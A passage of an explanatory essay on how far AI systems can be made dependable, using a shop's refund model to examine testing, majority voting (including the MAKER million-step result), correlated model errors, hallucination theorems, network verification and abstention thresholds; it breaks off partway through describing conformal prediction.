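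Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans…* (November 2026). That is almost exactly the distance in RAND's test, but the test also requires that nobody died in a crash involving the cars, whoever was at fault. A test that allowed one death would need about 435 million miles. Waymo also changed its software over those years, so by the strict rule only the miles driven by the current version count. RAND's death rate covers all American roads, whereas Waymo operates in selected cities.

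The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo's own analysis of those miles found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Injury crashes are far more common than deaths, so the same distance gives a much more precise estimate. If human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over those miles and Waymo's cars had 180, the uncertainty from chance alone would give a range of about 79% to 85% for the reduction. Software updates also matter less here, unless the newest version is several times worse than earlier versions were on average.

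A serious weakness may not show up in such an average. Fortune reports that on November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, so these incidents would not have changed its injury figures. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued to operate on city streets.

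Freeway closures make up a tiny share of the miles driven, so a car could mishandle every one without much effect on its average. The errors also look more systematic than random. Cars running the same software are likely to misread the same closure in the same way, as several did. To show with 95% confidence that its cars mishandle at most one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need them to handle about 3,000 different closures without a mistake, and miles on city streets would not count. Waymo could reach that number sooner by staging or simulating closures, but it would have to show that these were like real ones.

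## Can repeated sampling and voting remove errors?

A majority vote over repeated runs can bring the refund model's error rate down to any level the shop chooses if the right decision is the most likely one on every request and the runs fail independently. A small language model has completed a puzzle of more than a million steps this way without a mistake. But if a wrong answer is the most likely one on some inputs, extra votes make the model more likely to fail on them. Votes from several different models help less than expected because the models often make the same mistakes.

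### Why randomness does not rule out a guarantee

Computer scientists have long relied on algorithms that make random choices and sometimes give wrong answers. One is the Miller–Rabin test, which cryptographic software uses to check whether a large number is prime. Each run checks the number using a randomly chosen value. A prime always passes, and mathematicians have proved that a number that is not prime passes each run with a probability of at most 1/4. The chance that such a number passes 15 independent runs is therefore at most $(1/4)^{15}$, less than one in a billion.

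An algorithm that can err in either direction needs a majority vote. If each run is right with probability $p > 1/2$, the chance that the majority of $n$ runs is wrong is at most $e^{-2n(p-1/2)^2}$. Even if the algorithm is right only two-thirds of the time, a vote over 375 runs brings the error rate below one in a billion. The erratic refund model, which is right 98% of the time, needs only 15 runs. The shop could never establish such a low error rate by testing.

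It is hard to know whether the conditions hold. Mathematicians have proved that the Miller–Rabin test's limit of a quarter applies to every number that is not prime, but nobody has a comparable proof for a language model. High average accuracy is not enough to show that the conditions hold. The gift-card model is 98% accurate on average, yet it would still deny gift-card customers a refund however many votes were taken.

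Independence is easier to arrange when one model answers the same request repeatedly, since each run only needs fresh random choices. If the model's runs still tend to fail on the same requests, it is usually because some requests are much harder for it than others. Voting works even on a hard request if the right answer is the model's most likely answer.

### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) applied voting to Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving 20 disks from the first peg to the third takes at least $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. Leading models of the time could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate dropped to zero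 with more disks.

The system, MAKER, makes a separate call to the model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the current position, the previous move and a simple strategy that solves the puzzle. The model writes the next move and the resulting position, which go into the next prompt. Each call therefore involves one small decision and leaves out the long history that might lead the model to make errors.

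MAKER repeats each call until one answer has $k$ more votes than any other. It discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format, since both are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. With a limit of 750 tokens and $k=3$, GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

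The chance that a vote picks the right answer follows from a short argument. Suppose that the model gives the right answer with probability $p$ and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for voting. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, with $w$ votes for the wrong answer and $w+k$ for the right one. Its probability is $p^{w+k}(1-p)^w$. If every vote in the sequence switches sides, the wrong answer wins, and the probability is $(1-p)^{w+k}p^w$. The first probability is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times the second, whatever the value of $w$. A right result is therefore $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as a wrong one overall, and since the two chances add up to 1,

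$$P(\text{right})=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Raising this probability to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of completing the whole task. The table uses $p=0.99$ and a million steps.

| Required lead $k$ | Chance of an error on one step | Chance of no error in a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
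| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes errors about 99 times rarer, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. By the same formula, a model that errs once in 1,000 votes, as GPT-4.1 mini roughly did, has a 99.9% chance of finishing the puzzle at $k=3$. Small error rates compound over long tasks, but this seems a much smaller obstacle when a system can correct errors at every step.

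### When the model prefers a wrong answer

Now suppose that on 100 of the million steps, the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. The formula still applies, but $p$ is below a half on these steps. The chance of a right result on each one is 40% with a single vote, 23% at $k=3$, 16% at $k=4$ and 2% at $k=10$. One such step would cut the chance of finishing the task at $k=4$ from 99% to 16%. The chance of getting all 100 right is about $10^{-64}$ at $k=3$ and $10^{-78}$ at $k=4$.

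Average accuracy per step would hardly reveal the problem, because the 100 steps lower it only from 99% to 98.994%. Testing a sample of steps might miss it too. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps and found none that it got wrong both times. By the rule of three, this result still allowed for about 300 steps in the full puzzle on which the model would always fail. The full run showed that there were none, but the researchers could tell only because they already knew the right moves.

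MAKER came close to an error at step 10,241, where it needed 18 votes to reach a decision. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the model sometimes read the list from the wrong end. It mistook disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. Two sample answers with this error described the resulting position differently, so they counted as votes for different answers. The right answer won, and its lead grew when the researchers drew more samples. They could not explain why this step was so much harder than the others.

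Towers of Hanoi suits voting unusually well. Every move follows one of two rules, so the steps are nearly alike, and the prompt supplies the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program could also solve the puzzle, but argue that the puzzle is a good way to study whether models can carry out long tasks. The result shows that random errors need not limit the length of such tasks, but it provides little evidence about tasks with a few deceptive steps.

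### Independently written programs

The shop could collect votes from different models to try to remove errors that one model always makes. Engineers have tried something similar with conventional software since the 1970s. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system runs all of them and takes the majority result.

Voting among several programs greatly reduces errors if the programs fail independently. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers three programs that each fail once in a million executions. If their failures are independent, two of them will fail on the same execution about three times in a trillion, and a system that runs once a second will have about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without independence, that chance could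 be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100. Independence is also hard to confirm by testing, because engineers would have to show that each pair of programs almost never fails together, which takes as much testing as showing that the system itself almost never fails.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. They asked students at two American universities to write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked separately and produced 27 programs. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared their output with that of a carefully checked reference program.

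Of the 27 programs, six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on some inputs eight programs failed together, and the researchers rejected, at the 99% confidence level, the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people make the same mistakes even when they work separately.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several former students objected that the result came from a casual programming process and inadequate testing. In their own experiment, they reported finding only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input.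 They found no evidence that their critics had tested for independence. A NASA-led group tested 20 programs written by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and also rejected independence.

Voting removed most of the failures in Knight and Leveson's data. A single program failed on 700 inputs per million on average, while a majority vote of three programs failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about 1.5 per million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the remaining failures by a factor of nearly 30.

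The critics also argued that a vote gives a wrong result only if the programs make similar errors, since programs that fail in different ways will disagree. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no answer has also failed. How much this matters depends on the application. Swedish railways ran two signalling programs in the Gothenburg area and turned the signals red whenever the programs disagreed. This was acceptable because a train can wait at a red signal.

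Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Most of the failing programs made the same geometric error. They used the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them, which can be a different circle.

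A majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the 387 came from one bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average would have been 173. Voting was very effective at overruling this outlier but much less effective at removing the shared mistake. The programs written by OpenAI's Codex never failed, so a team that picked one of those would have gained nothing from a vote.

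### Do language models share their errors?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used published leaderboard answers to measure how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

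Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure based on the probabilities a model gives to each option. The measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance between two independent models of the same accuracy. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar errors. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

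Faulty answer keys could explain some of it. If the key to a question is wrong, accurate models will all give the correct answer, and the researchers will count this as a shared error, while weaker models will give a wider range of answers. These false errors make up a larger share of the counted errors as models make fewer real mistakes.

Results from 2026 do not settle whether more capable models share more errors. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* tested four groups of three models on medical questions. When the models could consult retrieved documents, all three models in the most capable group gave the same wrong answer nearly 40% more often than in the average group. But in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, the errors of the two best models, from Anthropic and Google, were almost unrelated (correlation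 0.12), while those of most other models were closely related (average correlation 0.90).

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems in five languages and also found that stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models. Even so, majority voting among five programs raised reliability only from 88% to 91%, or 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was only 24%. Asking the models for unconventional solutions made almost no difference.

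Better models can also make fewer errors in common even when a larger share of their errors coincide. If two models each get 20% of questions wrong and half of those errors coincide, both fail on 10% of questions. If two better models each get 5% wrong and 80% of those errors coincide, both fail on only 4%. The better pair is more dependable, although adding the second model helps less.

The most useful figure for a shop that combines models is how often they all fail on the same question, because a vote cannot choose an answer that no model gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this for 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, so no vote among them could have exceeded 94.8% accuracy. An estimate based on the correlations between pairs of models would have been less than half as high as the actual number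 of shared failures. Chen also gave models 79 science questions in two formats. At least one model got each question right when the questions were multiple choice, but all of them failed on 10 when they had to write their own answers.

Actual votes usually fall well short of this ceiling. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Chen found that when three models were about equally accurate, a vote among them was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than a vote among three answers from the best one.

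### Which tasks can a system split and vote on?

MAKER needs steps small enough that the right answer is the model's most likely one, and a way to tell when two answers are the same. Much office work has such steps. In the shop's monthly reconciliation, for example, an agent could match one refund at a time to a bank entry and return either a transaction number or "none", which a program can compare exactly. But if the bank changed its file format and the model misread the new one, every vote could contain the same error.

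Agreement becomes rare when each call covers many moves. At 99% accuracy per move, an agent that made 1,000 Towers of Hanoi moves in one call would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts. MAKER would need many more attempts to collect matching votes, so with the same $k$, solving the whole puzzle would cost about 23,000 times as much as it does with one move per call.

Other tasks have no simple test for whether two results agree. Two correct programs can contain completely different code, so a vote has to compare what they do on particular inputs, as in N-version programming. Two good replies to an angry customer may share almost no sentences. Another model could judge whether they are equivalent, but its errors would affect the vote. And if the company's policy only tells staff to be sympathetic, there may be no right answer for the votes to converge on.

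Someone also has to divide the task into steps. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from devising one, and MAKER only carried out a plan. In a preliminary experiment, they had the model divide multiplication problems itself and used voting to choose the divisions as well as the answers. This solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. A business project is much harder to divide, and every step can look correct even when the plan is bad.

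The shop can have agents vote on each proposed action before the system carries it out, and pay each refund only once. It cannot let five agents each pay the refund and then keep the most common result, because a payment is hard to undo. Voting works as long as the model can choose well from the information it already has. But if an agent has to email a customer to ask whether a parcel arrived, only one email can go out, and every later vote depends on the same reply. A misleading question in that email could lead all the later runs to the same wrong decision.

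## Can anything be proved about the model itself?

Testing cannot establish very low failure rates, and voting achieves them only under conditions that are hard to confirm, so a mathematical proof about the model would be valuable. Theorists have proved that some models must sometimes err, but their theorems do not rule out a dependable refund model. Engineers can prove that a small neural network behaves acceptably for a whole range of inputs. Nobody has done this for a general language model, because the calculation would be enormous and nobody can define a good answer precisely enough for a proof.

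### Facts that a model cannot know

A language model hallucinates when it generates a plausible falsehood. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) studies facts that follow no pattern, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday. It assumes ideal training data, with no errors and at most one such fact per document. It also assumes that false statements far outnumber true ones, and that the data give no clue about which unseen statements are true. The models it considers are close to calibrated. If a calibrated model generates each statement in a group with a probability of one in a million, those statements also have an average frequency of one in a million in the text it learned from.

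Suppose half of the training documents state a fact that appears in no other document. By a classic statistical estimate, about half of any new documents would then state a fact that the training data lack. A calibrated model must therefore generate unseen statements at least about half the time. It cannot tell the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all the unseen statements it generates will be false. With 99% confidence, the hallucination rate $h$ satisfies

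$$h\;\ge\; m-c-300\,r-\frac{6.2}{\sqrt n}$$

Here $m$ is the share of documents whose fact appears only once, $c$ measures miscalibration, $r$ is the ratio of true statements to false ones, and $n$ is the number of documents. If $m$ is 0.5, $n$ is one million, there are a million false statements for every true one, and the model is perfectly calibrated, at least 49% of its statements would be false.

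If $c$ is as large as $m$, the limit disappears. Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, because further training after this first stage (pretraining) reduces hallucination and makes models less calibrated. The formula also relies on the assumption that no unseen fact is much more common than the others. *Innovation* (2026) notes that without this assumption the error term grows with $n$, so the limit becomes meaningless for a large enough training set.

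The theorem also gives no reason to expect errors on facts that appear many times in the training data or that follow rules, such as arithmetic. A refund decision follows from the policy and the order record, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate for the refund model. The theorem would be relevant if the shop asked a model to recall a delivery date instead of looking it up.

### Generating answers and recognizing them

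Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to other kinds of error by comparing two tasks, generating a valid statement and recognizing one. They imagine a test in which half of the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random picks from a set of plausible errors. Let $V$ be the number of valid statements and $E$ the number of errors. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as accepted whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/E$. If the model misclassifies a share $q$ of the test, its error rate when generating text satisfies

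$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;2q-\frac{V}{E}-\delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, is another measure of miscalibration. It compares how often the model's own text and the training text score above $1/E$.

The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. Each error makes up $1/(2E)$ of the test. If the model accepts one, it generates that error with a probability above $1/E$, so this adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to $q$. The model can also reject valid statements by giving them too little probability. If it is calibrated, it still generates low-probability statements about as often as the training text contains them. The valid ones have a probability of at most $1/E$ each, so their total probability is at most $V/E$, and the rest of the low-probability output must be errors.

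For example, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so $V/E$ is about 0.5%. A calibrated model that misclassified 10% of the test would give a wrong birthday at least 19% of the time.

Other errors occur because a model is too weak for its task. Kalai and colleagues consider two sentences that begin "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". A model that uses only the previous two words has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", so it must be wrong at least half the time. Greater capability removes errors like this. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and found one. Reasoning does not help with facts that cannot be deduced, such as a stranger's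 birthday.

Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining. They point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database of questions and answers or with a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, adds that accuracy will not reach 100% even with larger models and web search, because some questions have no answer that a model could find. A model can still avoid false statements by abstaining on those questions.

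### A wrong answer for every program

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach a broader conclusion without assuming calibration. They treat a language model as a program that always produces an answer, and they count any difference from the correct answer as a hallucination. Using Cantor's diagonalization method, they list every model and every question, then choose the correct answers so that each model gets at least one wrong. In this small example, the correct answer to each question is one more than the answer in bold.

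| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 4 | **9** | 1 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 7 | **2** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 10 | 3 |

If the models are numbered and the correct answer to each question is defined to differ from the answer given by the model with the same number, then model 1 is wrong on question 1, model 2 is wrong on question 2, and so on. The list can include every stage of every model's training, so more data doesn't help. If the correct answer to question n is instead defined to differ from the answers of all models from 1 to n, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

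Xu and colleagues conclude that real models will hallucinate when used as general problem solvers, and that nobody should let them make safety-critical decisions automatically without aids such as guardrails, a knowledge base or human control. Their proof is weak support for these aids, though the aids may be sensible, because one can construct a set of "correct" answers that any given program fails to give. This is true even of the software that flies an airliner, but it does no harm because that software needs to be right about only one task. Similarly, the shop needs a model that applies one refund policy.

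Some of Xu and colleagues' other examples are closer to practice. One is listing every string of $n$ letters made up of *a* and *b*, which takes $2^n$ steps, or more than a trillion when $n$ is 40. A model whose running time grows only as a power of $n$ cannot do this for large $n$, even with more layers. Xu and colleagues accept that their main theorem does not apply to a model that gets information from a database or a calculator as well as from training examples.

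A model that never answers cannot hallucinate, so when abstention is allowed, the limit is on how many questions a model can answer. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) considers formal theories strong enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply. No program that always halts can answer "yes" to every statement such a theory proves and "no" to every statement it disproves, even if the program may abstain on all the others. This limit does not apply to simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where an algorithm can settle every statement, though sometimes very slowly. Rules such as a 30-day limit or a price cap are simpler still.

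A model can also fail on infinitely many inputs and still have a very low failure rate. Suppose half of all messages are one character long, a quarter are two characters long, and so on. A model that failed on every message longer than 30 characters, and no others, would fail on infinitely many messages but less than once in a billion uses. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that enough correct training data can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small, even when Xu and colleagues' result holds.

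Their proof uses an algorithm that memorizes its training examples. To cover every 20-character message made from 26 letters and a space, it would need more than $10^{28}$ examples. Suzuki and colleagues use the algorithm only to show that diagonalization cannot explain the errors of real models, and they succeed. But the shop still cannot tell how low its own model's failure rate is.

### Does "never" matter?

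A simpler argument against guarantees starts from how a model chooses tokens. It computes a score $z_k$ for each token $k$ and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

$$P(k)=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

*Sparse Text Generation* (2020) explains that softmax gives every token a nonzero probability because exponentials are always positive. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) makes the same point about every string of tokens. The refund model could therefore produce any text, and nobody could promise that it will never approve an invalid claim.

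This depends partly on the sampling settings. Top-k sampling chooses only from the $k$ most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling chooses only from the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total, such as 95%. Both give every other token a probability of exactly zero. They would prevent the refund model from replying with a random string of letters, but not from making the wrong decision when it assigns that decision a high probability.

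"Never" is also a stricter standard than engineers apply to processors or civil aircraft, where they accept a very low failure rate. Kalai and Vempala mention the positive-probability argument and reply that hallucinations will be rare if their probability is small. If the model wrongly approved one in a trillion invalid requests, a shop that received 1,000 invalid requests a day would go an average of 2.7 million years before the first mistake.

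Such a bound is hard to establish. The shop can calculate the probability of one response to one prompt by multiplying the token probabilities. But the model could word a wrongful approval in many ways, and a million wordings, each with a probability of one in a billion, would add up to one in 1,000. The bound would also have to cover every request that customers might write. To prove a bound like the one for the Miller–Rabin test, someone would have to show how the refund model's network responds to a whole range of inputs.

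### Following a range of inputs through a network

Engineers can prove things about small neural networks. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its original design used a table of advice of about two gigabytes. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace the table. Each network receives five numbers, including the distance and speed of another aircraft, and scores five options: no conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Each has 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights.

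In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a program called Reluplex to prove several properties of these networks. One is that if another aircraft is close, directly ahead and flying towards this one, the network will not report that there is no conflict. The proof covers every combination of distance, angle and speed in the specified range, while tests could check only some of them.

A toy network with one input shows how a verifier can do this. Each neuron computes a weighted sum and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the input $x$ lies between −1 and 1, the first neuron outputs $a=\max(0,x)$, the second outputs $b=\max(0,-x)$, and the network outputs $y=a+b$. The verifier has to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5.

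The verifier first works out a range for each neuron. Both $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between 0 and 2. This range is too wide to prove the property because it allows $a$ and $b$ to be 1 at the same time, which no input can cause. The verifier therefore splits the problem at $x=0$. When $x$ is negative, $a$ is 0, and when $x$ is positive, $b$ is 0. In both cases $y$ is at most 1, which proves the property.

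Each neuron that could be either on or off may double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids such rapid growth in the worst case. In practice, verifiers can rule out most cases. Newer verifiers also track how neurons depend on each other, which gives narrower ranges and requires fewer splits.

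α,β-CROWN, which won the annual competition for these tools from 2021 to 2024, can handle some image-recognition networks with millions of parameters. The competition has included one with 138 million. The usual task is to prove that no small change to one particular picture alters the network's answer, which is a much narrower property than those of ACAS Xu. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model by current standards, has 8 billion parameters. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) applies techniques for splitting a large network across several processors, which developers also use to train language models. More processors provide more memory, but they cannot keep up with a number of cases that doubles with each uncertain neuron.

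Even a successful proof relies on assumptions that it does not verify. Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds its results. A proof about the advice ACAS Xu gives does not guarantee that the aircraft will avoid a collision, because that also depends on the aircraft's sensors and on how it carries out the advice.

### A guarantee from random noise

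Randomised smoothing avoids the growth in cases because it only requires running the network many times. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed its best-known form in 2019 for networks that classify images. They add random noise to every number in the picture, run the network on many noisy copies and take the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the network gives the same answer on a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, and $p$ is above one half, then no change to the picture smaller than

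$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the most common answer. The size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squares. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies. For $p=0.99$ it is 2.33, so with $\sigma=0.5$ the radius is about 1.16.

The formula comes from the worst case for a change of a given size. A change moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the copies that receive the common answer from the rest, and the cloud moves straight towards the boundary. After a move of length $R$, the share that still receives the common answer is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-R/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given point. This share stays above one half as long as $R$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

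A radius of 1.16 is small for an image. A typical image for these networks has about 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1. A change of length 1.16, spread evenly over all of them, would alter each by 0.003, less than one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale.

Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so the guarantee is probabilistic and rests on a statistical estimate. By the rule of three, about 300 noisy copies with the same answer would show with 95% confidence that $p$ is at least 0.99. Raising the radius from 2.33 to 4 standard deviations would require about 95,000 copies with the same answer. More noise also increases the radius but makes the picture harder to recognize.

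The guarantee covers only whether the answer stays the same. A smoothed version of the gift-card model might come with a certificate that small changes to a gift-card request would not alter its refusal.

Text also has no natural measure of how small a change is. Researchers have developed versions for text that delete or replace words at random and can guarantee that changing a few words will not alter the answer. But "the parcel has arrived" and "the parcel has not arrived" differ by one word and may call for different decisions, while two customers can make the same request in entirely different words.

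### Would a more capable model be easier to verify?

Greater capability can help with smoothing. A network that recognizes noisy pictures better has a higher $p$, and raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 1.16 to 1.55. For methods that follow ranges through a network, capability usually makes the problem harder, because more capable models tend to be larger. They also reason at greater length, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so a verifier would have to follow a range of inputs through the network hundreds or thousands of times. Small networks that do one job, as with ACAS Xu, are easier to verify, and so are ordinary programs written by a capable model.

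A faster verifier would not solve the lack of a specification. ACAS Xu receives physical quantities, so engineers can define "directly ahead" as a range of angles. The shop would have to define the set of all messages that ask for a refund after the deadline, including vague, misspelled or untrue ones, and then define an acceptable reply to each. Xu and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that every question has one correct answer, and Kalai and colleagues by taking the set of errors as given. These assumptions are fine for a theorem about error rates, but a verifier needs an actual rule that decides which outputs are errors.

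A capable model could help draft such a rule and look for cases it misses. The shop would still have to decide whether the rule matches its intentions, and it can't prove how much sympathy a customer with damaged goods deserves.

An open-weight model has a finite description that can be verified, consisting of its weights and the program that runs them. Qin and colleagues proved that their system repeats its output for the same request, and Wadhwa and colleagues can bound the probability of a violation on a single prompt. Some critics argue that formal verification cannot carry over to language models at all. They say it requires fixed rules for how a system moves from one state to the next, while a model's output depends on its whole context and on the servers that run it, so there is no finite description to verify. This objection is reasonable for a model that customers can reach only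 through a company's servers, since they cannot inspect it.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies model checking to the text a language model generates. Model checking explores the states a system can reach, and PCTL is a logic for statements such as "the chance of reaching a forbidden state within 20 steps is below 1%". Limiting the length of the text matters because the number of possible responses grows quickly with length. With ten possible tokens at each step, there are 10 billion possible responses of ten tokens.

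*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) looks for a way to verify language models using weighted automata, simpler machines that move between states and attach a numerical weight to each move. Engineers have long had methods for proving properties of automata. But to apply a proof about the automaton to the language model, they would also have to prove that the two behave alike on every input that matters.

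## Can a model be made to abstain when it would be wrong?

Because nobody can prove that the refund model always decides correctly, the shop could let it decide only the requests for which its confidence score is high and send the rest to staff. No method makes a model abstain exactly when it would be wrong, but if the shop knows the right decisions for about 1,000 past requests, it can set a cut-off that keeps errors below a chosen rate on average. This works for any model, although with a weak one most requests will go to staff. The guarantee does not cover every group of customers, and it holds only while new requests resemble the old ones.

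### Answering only above a threshold

In selective prediction, a model answers if its confidence reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers often trace the idea to Chow, who worked out in 1970 how to balance the cost of errors against the cost of rejecting cases. A higher threshold usually lowers the error rate among the answers, known as the selective risk, but it leaves more work for people. For 1,000 requests to the refund model, the results might look like this:

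| Threshold | Requests the model decides | Mistakes | Error rate among its decisions | Requests for staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% | 0 |
| 0.80 | 950 | 10 | 1.1% | 50 |
| 0.95 | 800 | 4 | 0.5% | 200 |
| 0.99 | 500 | 1 | 0.2% | 500 |

With a threshold of 0.80, staff handle 50 requests and prevent ten mistakes. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 gives them 300 more requests and prevents only three more mistakes. The trade-off depends on how well the model's confidence separates its right decisions from its wrong ones, and a threshold can't catch mistakes made with confidence above it. If the gift-card model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.98 on every gift-card request, a threshold of 0.95 lets all its mistakes on those requests through.

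The table's error rates come from one sample, so the shop has to allow for chance before it promises a true rate below 1%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes a method that starts with the strictest threshold and calculates the highest error rate consistent with the results. A threshold of 0.99 passes because one mistake in 500 decisions is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 0.9%. A threshold of 0.95 fails because four mistakes in 800 are consistent with a rate of up to 1.1%. The shop would have to use 0.99, even though the observed error rate at 0.95 was only half the 1% target. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) applies a similar rule to language models and allows any measure of uncertainty.

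Developers can also train a model to say that it doesn't know. This fixes the balance between how many questions the model answers and how many it gets wrong, whereas an operator can move a threshold at any time. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues that a fair test should compare the two approaches' error rates with the threshold set so that both answer the same share of questions.

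### Turning confidence into a guarantee

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the late 1990s, gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. Suppose the shop has four options when goods arrive damaged: a full refund, a partial refund, a replacement or a refusal. It wants the set to contain the right option at least 90% of the time. The usual procedure has four steps:

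1. Collect 999 past requests with known right decisions, none of which the model saw in training. This is the calibration set.
2. Give each request a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right decision. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
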